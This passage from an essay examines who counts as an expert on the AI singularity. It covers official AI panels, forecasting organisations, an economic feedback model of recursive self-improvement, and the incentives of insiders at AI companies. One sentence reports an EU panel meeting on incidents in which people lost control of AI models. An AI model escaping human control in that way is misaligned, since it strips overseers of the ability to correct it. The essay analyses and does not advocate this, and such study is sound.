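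The term "epistemic community" has an older and more demanding meaning. The political scientist Peter Haas used it for a network of professionals with recognised competence in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applies his definition to AI researchers and finds their claim to expertise "in the domain of AI" valid. It also lists five conditions under which such communities influence policy, taken from the political scientist Mai'a Cross:

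- the issue is uncertain and prominent;
- the community has access to decision-makers;
- the policy field is coherent;
- the community gets involved early, while the questions are still technical;
- it is credible, and more united than its competitors.

A community could meet all five conditions and still be wrong about the future. Under the last condition, unity even counts in a community's favor, which is doubtful on a question with little evidence.

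### Published forecasts and scores

Forecasting organisations come closest to testing what people say about the future. On Metaculus, which opened in 2015, anyone can give a probability for a stated event, and the site scores the forecasts once the outcome is known. A student with no publications can build a better record there than a professor. But few people outside forecasting could name a top scorer, and governments and newspapers seldom treat a good score alone as a qualification.

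The research organisations Epoch AI and METR are known mainly for measurement. Epoch AI collects data on the computing power, cost and performance of AI systems. METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and reports how long a skilled person would need for the ones the agents can complete. Both have earned standing by publishing methods and figures that other people can check. Accurate measurements of the past few years are valuable evidence for a forecast, but someone still has to judge whether the trend will continue.

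The AI Futures Project gained its audience through *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. The project's founder, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it with his co-authors in April 2025. In 2021 he had posted a year-by-year scenario of AI progress up to 2026, and many readers later thought it had anticipated the rise of chatbots well. A dated scenario exposes its authors to embarrassment in a way that an open letter does not. But *AI 2027* became famous long before most of its dates had arrived, so its fame is little evidence of its accuracy.

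Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, assess this whole field for RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government. They disclose that language models wrote most of the first draft, which the researchers directed, checked and revised. The people they thank for comments include Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of short timelines. A policy institute therefore now wants advice from both.

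Sarma and colleagues at RAND find AI forecasting immature, because too few forecasts have resolved for anyone to judge calibration and the most influential models lack independent checks. Yet they refer to "credible forecasters", including leaders of AI laboratories, who expect AGI within one to four years. With so few resolved forecasts, that credibility can hardly rest on accuracy scores, and it presumably comes from the forecasters' positions and their access to the newest systems. The team recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, a condition that laboratory leaders cannot meet.

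### Official panels

Governments and international bodies need rules for choosing experts. Three recent panels used different rules.

The International AI Safety Report, a review of evidence on advanced AI, came out of the summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Britain asked Bengio to chair it. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice describes him as a Turing Award winner and a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, so a prize and an earlier official post helped to justify a new one. Under the report's principles, published by the UK government, the chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, so one scientist's standing passes to the people he picks. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, had 100 expert contributors, who together had full discretion over the content.

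Each of the 30 countries invited to the summit may nominate a member to a separate advisory panel, as may the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. According to the UK government, Canada chose its chief science adviser and Brazil a professor at the University of São Paulo's Institute of Mathematics and Computer Sciences, while Australia's nomination was still pending in July 2025. Members could also work in industry. LBC's *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled* (2024) mentions Sony's chief technology officer among the advisers. The members also promise to promote the findings at home, a role that is as much diplomatic as scientific.

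The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. The United Nations' *FAQ* says more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call. The criteria were outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and sexes, with "due consideration" for candidates nominated by member states. The Secretary-General recommended the final list. People from companies can serve, but all members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) also require one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Ressa's work on press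 freedom and disinformation is relevant to a panel that studies AI's effects on society, but it would count for much less in a dispute over whether AI can improve itself.

UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States objected to the panel and asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The Inquirer quotes the American delegate's complaint about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres says that two UN agencies and the UN's digital office had reviewed the candidates independently. The published criteria are so broad that many different lists of 40 could have satisfied them, and they do not explain why the reviewers preferred this one.

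The EU's scientific panel has the strictest rules on industry ties. It advises the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The criteria in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) include a doctorate or equivalent experience, professional experience, and "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects.

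| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The chair appoints writers; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends; the General Assembly appoints | The European Commission |
| Knowledge | A range of backgrounds and areas of expertise | Outstanding expertise in AI or related fields; interdisciplinary perspective | Doctorate or equivalent; proven scientific impact |
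| Nationality | One adviser for each nominating country or body | At most two members of any nationality | At least four fifths from the EU or associated EFTA countries; at most three from each |
| Ties to AI companies | Industry employees can advise | Members must disclose interests | No job or relevant contract with an AI provider during the term |
| Forecasting record | Not a criterion | Not a criterion | Not a criterion, though forecasting is a listed field |

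The EU's independence rule is stricter about current ties than past ones. One panel member, Miles Brundage, led OpenAI's work on AGI readiness until 2024. Applicants had to declare their professional ties and research funding from the previous five years, including money from non-profit organisations. They therefore had to declare any grant from a philanthropic funder of AI safety, but such a grant does not disqualify anyone. This is a sensible compromise if the panel wants people who know how AI companies work, though it leaves readers to decide how much an old connection matters.

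Two of the subjects the European Commission listed as relevant bear directly on the singularity: forecasting AI capabilities and risks, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Applicants could claim expertise in either, but the Commission asked them for a statement of motivation, a CV and a declaration of interests, not for a record of past predictions. The Commission reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of AI models, and about technical developments that included recursive self-improvement.

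### Closed circles and commercial interests

Bengio is also one of the EU panel's 60 members. He has therefore had a part in all three bodies, so any agreement among their reports will partly reflect his involvement in each. The EU panel's members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. He once worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and then ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. But the influence of any single circle is limited, because the nationality rules bring in people from dozens of countries and most of the EU panel's members work in universities, according to European Commission figures.

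Defenders of these appointments can reply that few others did the work. When governments began to worry in 2023 about losing control of AI, most of the people who had studied the problem for years belonged to the community that Ahmed and her colleagues describe. That explains why officials called on them and fairly answers the charge of favouritism, but it does not show that their conclusions are right. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building an intellectual world outside the universities, these researchers escaped some of academia's burdens and perhaps lost some of its strengths. Independent peer review is an obvious candidate for such a loss.

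Critics disagree about which way commercial interests skew the debate over AI. In a passage that Fisher and Severini quote, the investor Marc Andreessen accuses some people who warn about AI of being "self-interested opportunists" who want regulation to keep out new competitors. Andreessen himself invests in AI and has his own reasons for disliking regulation. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes a broader charge from an introduction by the social scientists Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who write that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists appear to limit what computer scientists can publish. If they are right, a count of published opinions in computer science would understate dissent.

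But critics have platforms too. The special issue of the journal *First Monday* that Burrell and Metcalf introduced carried both the study by Ahmed and her colleagues and an attack by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres on the ideologies behind the pursuit of AGI. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton, and Acemoglu has a Nobel prize and a newspaper audience. Publishing a criticism gives its author less influence than a seat on an official panel, but it lets outsiders find the opposing case.

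Fisher and Severini would like more philosophers of history, science and technology, and more political theorists, to be recognised as experts. These scholars could expose assumptions that engineers share without noticing, but their degrees are no better evidence of forecasting skill than a Turing Award is. The official panels could test their members' forecasting skill fairly easily. Each panel could ask members at the start of their terms how likely particular events are by given dates, then score the forecasts at the end. Terms last two years on the EU panel and three on the UN's, which is long enough for many questions about AI to resolve.

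## Which kinds of knowledge bear on which part of the claim?

The official panels recruit from many disciplines because no single discipline covers the whole singularity claim. The claim can be written as an argument with five steps, each of which draws on different knowledge. In 2021 Karnofsky listed the questions that researchers had studied to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, and noted the disciplines that each question needs. The table matches most of his list to the five steps.

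| Step | Knowledge that bears on it | Karnofsky's questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines can have general intelligence | Philosophy of mind, cognitive science, neuroscience | How do AI models compare with human and animal brains? |
| 2. Present or foreseeable methods will produce it | Machine learning, trends in hardware and energy | Is AI becoming more impressive? What would it cost to train a system for a difficult task? |
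| 3. AI can then do AI research | Measurement of research work | None |
| 4. The gains feed on themselves | Economics of research | None |
| 5. Society changes abruptly | Growth economics, history of technology, political science | How likely is explosive economic growth this century? |

Each step assumes the earlier ones, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gave every step an 80% chance if the earlier ones held would give the whole claim 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A discovery that made step 1 certain would raise this only to 41%. The dependence is not strict, because a system could start improving AI before it was generally intelligent, and AI could transform society without any feedback at step 4.

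The choice of discipline can matter more than the quality of the work within it. One of Karnofsky's methods estimates the cost of training an AI model as large as a human brain, and from it he took about an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Another uses only how long people have tried to build such AI, how much they have invested and their lack of success so far. Its central estimate for 2100 was 20%. Machine-learning researchers reviewed the first study and academics who work on probability reviewed the second, but a review within one discipline cannot show how to combine the two estimates.

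Karnofsky concluded that these topics had no field of experts devoted to them. He also doubted that they were suited to being an academic field, since predicting an election, for example, is a different activity from political science. In 2026 there is still no field of experts devoted to the argument as a whole. Sarma and colleagues find that AGI forecasting relies on a narrow set of disciplines, and want it to include econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and people who study complex systems.

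However, economists have begun to fill the two blanks in the table, so parts of the question now have specialists, even though the whole does not. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models step 4 and collects the measurements that bear on step 3. Its nine authors are all economists, and they build on work about AI and economic growth that goes back to 2017.

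### Minds, brains and machines

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument against machine understanding. In 1980 he imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese. People outside think the person knows Chinese, but the person does not understand the questions or the answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Fisher and Severini count him and the philosopher Colin McGinn among the strongest sceptics of the singularity, on the ground that intelligence may depend on something in biology that machines lack.

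The later steps don't depend on the outcome of this dispute. A machine that designed a better machine without understanding anything would suffice for Good's argument. Philosophy of mind is highly relevant to whether such a machine would have experiences or deserve moral concern, but has little bearing on how fast machines would improve.

Philosophers have also pointed to a more practical obstacle, the *frame problem*. A person who moves a cup knows without thinking that the cup's position has changed and the colour of the walls has not. A program that reasons from explicit rules seems to need an endless list of further rules for everything that stays the same. Fisher and Severini suggest that telling relevant from irrelevant information may be a threshold that machines have yet to cross. Language models don't work from lists of rules, so they don't face the problem in its original form.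 Researchers can test whether the models pick out relevant information reliably enough, and the answer may differ from task to task.

Neuroscience offers a stronger reason to accept step 1, because brains are physical objects and some of them are generally intelligent. Neuroscientists can also estimate roughly how much computation a brain performs, which engineers can compare with their machines. Bostrom adds that transistors work tens of millions of times faster than neurons. Engineers would still need to know what program to run and how to train it, and a computer could match the brain's raw computation for decades before anyone found out.

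The physicist Theodore Modis raises a different objection in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He argues that human intelligence includes the body's ability to grow, heal and fight disease, which scientists barely understand, and that a machine would need bodies and laboratories to study that ability. This is a fair objection to forecasts of machines that can do everything people can. It is weaker against steps 3 and 4, since most AI research consists of writing and running programs.

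### Extending the trends

Machine-learning researchers have their clearest claim to expertise at step 2, because they can measure how performance changes as developers spend more on training. Cunningham and colleagues gather the main estimates. The computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year. Together, these trends increase what researchers call effective compute twelve- to fifteenfold a year.

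The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

A straight line on such a graph doesn't show which score, if any, would amount to general intelligence. The algorithmic part is also uncertain, because researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from the improvement that extra computing power doesn't explain. Estimates for training a basic language model range from 1.5-fold a year at small scale to threefold, and one estimate covering every stage of development reaches tenfold.

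Machine-learning researchers can only partly answer whether the trends will last, because larger training runs also need chips, electricity and money. Cunningham and colleagues think the economy might grow too slowly to pay for them. They also cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An energy analyst or a specialist in planning law may know more about those constraints than someone who trains neural networks.

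### Exponentials and S-curves

Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* treats the whole idea as fundamentally a claim about the future growth rate of machine intelligence. The longest dispute about such growth rates is between Kurzweil and Modis, whose list of milestones in the history of the universe Kurzweil used in *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis argues that natural growth never stays exponential. It follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows down and levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula is

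*X* = *M* / (1 + e^(−α(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *X* is the growth achieved by time *t*, *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the midpoint and α is the steepness. The proportional growth rate at any moment is α(1 − *X*/*M*). When *X* has reached 1% of the ceiling, the rate is 0.99α, and at 5% it is 0.95α. On a noisy graph nobody could tell these apart, although one process can still grow a hundredfold and the other only twentyfold.

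Modis calculates that an S-curve falls clearly behind the matching exponential, by 15%, only when it reaches 13% of its ceiling. He places the "knee" of Kurzweil's curves, where growth starts to have a serious effect on society, at about 7% of the ceiling or higher. That leaves at most fourteenfold growth after the knee, which he considers too little for a singularity. His conclusion depends heavily on where he puts the knee, which he acknowledges is subjectively defined.

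Kurzweil agrees that each technology's growth follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but he expects a new technology to take over each time, so that overall progress remains exponential. Modis replies that the series of S-curves will also level off. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil thinks he and Modis disagree only about how long this will take. Kurzweil's singularity does not require infinite growth. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see. Growth with a ceiling could produce such a horizon if the ceiling were high enough.

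Modis's own forecasts have a mixed record. He fitted an S-curve to American deaths from AIDS up to 1988, which gave a ceiling of 2.3% of all deaths. He reports that the figures for the following years matched this forecast, while others at the time feared far worse. But he also put the ceiling for internet use in the United States at 72% of the population, and Fisher and Severini give a recent figure of about 92%.

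In 2012 Modis fitted an exponential curve and an S-curve to 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, and both gave poor forecasts. The exponential curve implied five more milestones between 2009 and 2021 and infinite change soon after 2022. The S-curve implied none before 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet, which puts it at least eight years earlier than the S-curve implied. He expects the next milestone in about 2050 to 2052.

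The data were too weak to settle the matter. One of Modis's timelines consisted of his own guesses, and another came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted for his class. Modis wonders whether milestones seem to crowd together only because people remember recent events better. The historian Henry Adams had looked for a similar pattern in the early twentieth century. He extended the growth of coal extraction into a general law, and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

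Both men accept that there is a ceiling, but neither can find its height by fitting a curve to early data. Estimating it requires knowledge of the particular technology, such as the physics of chips or the supply of electricity.

### Measuring AI's share of AI research

Step 3 was guesswork when Karnofsky drew up his list, but people can now watch AI do some of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the change at Anthropic. Until 2023, its staff wrote code and documents much as people did at any technology firm. They then copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit entire files.

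Spending is the easiest thing to count. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures show that researchers find the tools worth using, but they measure the inputs to research, not how much faster it advances.

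Researchers' own estimates of the benefit of AI tools vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey of technical workers and about 4 times among Anthropic's staff, though they think the Anthropic figure is very likely too high. Such reports call for caution because, in a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

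Tests against people avoid that problem. Developers report that their recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make a program run faster or better, but often fail at complex debugging. Anthropic has also compared AI and human decisions about the next step in a research project. Its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025.

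An experiment with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible, suggests one limit. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that each 1% gain in speed cost about $2,500 in human labour. An AI agent found its first gains much more cheaply, but its progress almost stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and his co-author Manish Shetty compare the agent to an apple-picker who quickly strips the lower branches but cannot reach the rest. The agent's results came from a single run, and a newer model or a different method might do better.

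The people who know most about step 3 are those who design and run such tests and those with access to AI companies' private records. The tests work best when a computer can score the result immediately. They are much less informative about whether AI can choose a good research question, because it may take years to find out whether a choice was good.

### The feedback model

Good wrote that once an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this does not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. They start from economist Charles Jones's model of innovation, which has two opposing forces.

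Let *A* be the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI algorithms, and let *R* be research effort. The model says that *A* has a percentage growth rate proportional to

*R*^λ × *A*^(−β).

The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and lower if researchers get in one another's way or repeat one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *R* stays fixed and β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* takes 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as long as the one before.

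Now suppose that AI supplies the research, so that *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the factor is about 0.81. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes just under ten months and the third about eight. Infinitely many doublings fit into

1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3 years,

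if one uses the unrounded factor. This is the same kind of sum as Chalmers's, with a gentler ratio. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, the factor is about 1.15, so progress keeps slowing down even though AI does all the research. Ten doublings, which multiply *A* by about a thousand, take less than five years in the fast case and about twenty in the slow one.

The process speeds up if λ is greater than β. Economists can estimate the ratio λ/β, the return to research, without knowing either number separately. When technology grows at a steady rate, the ratio equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

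The standard evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), which calculates that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Density doubled about 21 times over that period while research effort doubled about four times, which implies a return to research of around 5 doublings in density per doubling of effort. For the economy as a whole, the paper finds that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If overall productivity grows by 2% a year, it doubles once in 35 years while research effort has to double nearly three times, so the return is only about 0.4.

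The same study can therefore support either side, depending on whether AI research is more like chip-making or the rest of the economy. The high return in chip-making did not cause explosive growth, because human researchers did the work and their number did not rise in proportion to chip density. Economists can measure the returns in each industry, but choosing the right comparison takes knowledge of AI research.

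In a rough estimate for AI, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives a return to research of 1. Feedback would then sustain an acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch index, roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual increase at about 9% a point by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Reaching 15% a point would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

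The simple model assumes that research effort grows in proportion to *A*. On these figures, better AI without more staff or chips would raise it only in proportion to about *A*^0.6. Even the fast example would then slowly fizzle out, because λ × 0.6 is 0.48, slightly less than β. But the economists expect each further point to bring a larger benefit, as happened between early language models and recent ones.

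The estimate is also easy to overturn. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest rate Cunningham and colleagues list, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, and the reported gain of 9% exceeds it. But if the true productivity gain was only twofold, the 9% figure falls to about 4% a point, which is below the threshold again. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calculation "very loose" and says that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

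Most of the missing numbers could come only from AI companies. Outside economists can estimate β from decades of published data in other industries. For AI, estimating λ separately would require something like an experiment in which a company gave randomly chosen teams more researchers or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. They found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI models to do research.

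Fast progress alone doesn't show that feedback is at work, so a steep graph of AI capabilities is weak evidence for step 4 unless someone has separated out what caused the rise. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger amount of further improvement, and the effects build up from one generation of AI to the next. AI can improve quickly while the number is below 1, for instance because companies are buying more chips. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

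### Where computing limits break the model

The doublings can continue endlessly only in theory. In the fast example, the twentieth would take about a week, much less time than developers need to train a large new model.

Limits could appear well before that, because research needs computing power as well as researchers. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. In the extreme case, the supply of computing keeps *R* fixed, and each doubling in the fast example takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, instead of 0.81 times. Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, had already tried to measure how far extra researchers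 can make up for a shortage of computing, but their results were inconclusive.

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to pay off. Researchers led by Hans Gundlach found that past algorithmic gains were bigger at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *C* is the capability of the AI and *T* is the computing used to train it. Once *A* is greater than *T*, further improvements to algorithms add nothing until the developers obtain more computing.

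AI may also speed up some parts of the work and leave others alone. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing. If AI cut the computing for one of them to almost nothing, training would still need at least half as much computing as before, so overall efficiency could at most double. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

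These limits are not absolute. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large training runs because they kept getting more computing, and a shortage might push them, or AI systems doing their work, towards methods that suit small runs. Better AI also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips. That feedback depends on customers, investors and construction, so it's slower than feedback through software alone. Engineers know most about which experiments need large computers, while economists can better judge how quickly the supply of computing can grow.

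### From better AI to a changed society

An acceleration in AI research might not spread to the rest of society. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI might improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and much more slowly at management or medicine. The economists think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term.

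Growth economists define this step most precisely. Karnofsky's sources define explosive growth as the world economy growing more than 30% a year, a rate that would double output about every two years and eight months. In *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, Pethokoukis (2026) likewise defines the singularity as economic growth so fast that the intuitions of standard economics start to fail. Business surveys don't show such growth yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

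A survey of executives is good evidence about the recent past, but executives have no special knowledge of what much better AI could do. Economic theory can set out the conditions for explosive growth, such as AI being able to replace workers in nearly every task, with no remaining tasks that hold back the rest. Economists cannot learn from theory alone which of these conditions will be met.

The history of technology offers examples of how long such changes take. The economic historian Paul David found that American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations, because owners had to redesign their buildings and methods before they could benefit from electric motors. This is a good reason to expect a delay between an invention and its effects, but we can't infer from it how long the delay would be for AI, which might help plan the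 reorganisation.

Modis makes a much bolder historical claim, that society automatically restrains runaway trends. His main example is the American death rate from car accidents, which stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for decades while the number of cars grew enormously. He argues that the road-safety campaigner Ralph Nader was unknowingly part of this process, and that someone else would have done the same if Nader had not. If activism and the lack of it both count as society regulating itself, we can't use the theory to predict whether anyone would restrain AI.

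Political scientists study this more directly. They can identify who has the power to block a data centre or delay a model's release, and how governments have responded to earlier shocks. Cunningham and colleagues note that the Trump administration had favoured light regulation but responded to Anthropic's Mythos model with new policies. They also warn that rapid change could temporarily give political elites much more power, which they might use to capture institutions. These are reasons to doubt any forecast of social change based on AI capabilities alone, but they give little help in predicting when that change would happen.

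### Engineering disputes and historical ones

Fisher and Severini argue that debates about AI's future are fundamentally philosophical disagreements about history and technological change, and only secondarily about engineering. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. They say the two camps disagree on three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead people can usefully predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stagnate. They maintain that none of the answers can be scientifically proven.

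They published this in January 2025, shortly before AI agents became common in programming, so later evidence partly tests it. That evidence has most changed the dispute over step 3, which used to be a general argument about whether AI could contribute to research and is now about how much it contributes to particular tasks.

New evidence has also narrowed an objection by Acemoglu, one of Fisher and Severini's leading sceptics. He argued that without good information about the desired outcome, AI learns by copying people and will not outperform them. AI has since beaten skilled people at some optimisation problems, but those problems have clear scores. His argument still stands, though largely untested, for work such as management, where good results are hard to define.

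Whether innovation will speed up is more open to evidence than Fisher and Severini allow. They describe three possible futures, in which bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, more slowly, or at the same rate. The feedback model expresses much the same contrast through λ and β, and economists can try to measure their ratio. Present estimates are poor, but better data from AI companies would improve them, and economists could interpret most of those data without a philosophy of history.

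Technical evidence has hardly affected the other disputes. Searle's argument concerns understanding, so no test score can refute it. Kurzweil and Modis still disagree about when growth will level off. Acemoglu and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distrust long-range technological prediction, whereas Bostrom and Kurzweil think it is worth attempting. How society would respond to much more capable AI is as uncertain as before. These disputes fit Fisher and Severini's thesis well.

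Sarma and colleagues offer some further support for it. They report that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risks. More technical knowledge is unlikely to make such people agree. But their differences need not come from beliefs about history. Two economists could share a view of the Industrial Revolution and still disagree about feedback because one trusts the estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year and the other trusts the estimate that they improve tenfold.

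Fisher and Severini also overstate what a believer in AGI has to defend when they say that such a person must argue that technology will keep progressing exponentially. AGI requires only that progress in AI last long enough to reach a certain level, and even an intelligence explosion could be a few years of rapid improvement followed by a plateau. Slow progress in farming or cancer research would not rule out either.

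Their case for consulting more philosophers, historians and political theorists is therefore strong for some steps and weak for others. Historians could examine whether electricity or the computer is a fair comparison for AI, and philosophers could separate claims about understanding from claims about performance. Neither group has much to add about how quickly an AI agent can speed up a training run.

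Fisher and Severini take from Vinge the point that companies and governments that believe AGI is inevitable have a strong reason to race for it, and that their race could bring about what they predicted. Political theorists may be most useful on this point, because how far companies and governments would go depends partly on their rivals, laws and voters. A researcher who trains neural networks has no special knowledge of these.

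## Do the people who build AI know more about where it is heading?

A researcher who trains neural networks may have no special insight into laws or voters, but the staff of AI companies know things about the technology that outsiders cannot look up. They also benefit when people believe them. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that company leaders in early 2025 had the best view of the next generation of systems and had been among the most accurate about recent progress, but had also been too optimistic and had an incentive to promote their own work.

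### What builders can see

Companies finish training models months before the public can use them, and some models are never released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. Staff also know which training runs their company has planned and paid for, so they can foresee some of the next year's progress without any theory of AI.

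Their knowledge of failed experiments may be just as valuable. Researchers mostly publish what worked, so someone who reads every paper still can't tell how many similar ideas failed or which obstacles several teams have repeatedly hit. People who train models for a living also learn to sense whether a bad result comes from a programming mistake or a real limit of the method. This skill is part of their contributory expertise and is hard to pass on in writing.

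Private information raised METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up since October 2025. Adding the newest internal models moved the estimated pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had kept its old pace, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had expected research to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. According to Mowshowitz, people inside the companies had been saying for some time that things were moving faster than that.

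In this case the insiders were more accurate than some very well-informed outsiders, but they were describing what was already happening in their own laboratories. Using a model a few months before its release helps a great deal with a forecast for next year, but very little with one for 2045.

### Oil companies and the climate

Karnofsky thinks it would be a mistake to rely on AI researchers alone. He compares asking people who build ever more powerful models when transformative AI will come to asking solar or oil companies to forecast carbon emissions and climate change. He grants that they "certainly have part of the picture". An oil company knows the size of its reserves and which wells it plans to drill, and a solar manufacturer knows how fast its costs are falling. Anyone forecasting emissions would want those figures, but would also have to estimate demand, government policy and rival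 producers' plans, and knowing how to drill a well doesn't help with any of these.

A company can know a great deal about a subject and still be a poor source on it, as the oil industry's history shows. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues reported in *Science* that Exxon's scientists had projected global warming accurately from the late 1970s onwards. For much of that time the company publicly cast doubt on climate science, so its statements would have misled anyone who relied on them.

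Many AI researchers also see only a small part of the field. 80,000 Hours points out that someone can publish AI papers by specialising in one type of algorithm, which doesn't prepare them to judge broad trends. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company who makes chips run more efficiently may have no better idea than an outsider of how well the next model will reason, especially if the company restricts who can see the results.

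People who build AI have financial incentives, since company leaders need investors and many employees own shares whose value depends on what people expect of AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market when it invited METR to review its data. People who expect little from AI are also less likely to take a job building it, which creates a selection effect.

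Some of these pressures discourage bold claims. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share measures of how much AI speeds up their research, since competitors could learn from them and regulators might react. A company can emphasise how much work its AI does to impress investors, but may prefer a low figure if a high one would trigger its own safety rules. 80,000 Hours guesses that progress will be slower than company leaders expect, perhaps by only a few years. But if the bias can go either way, outsiders can't correct for it by adding the same few years to every forecast.

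### A test on working programmers

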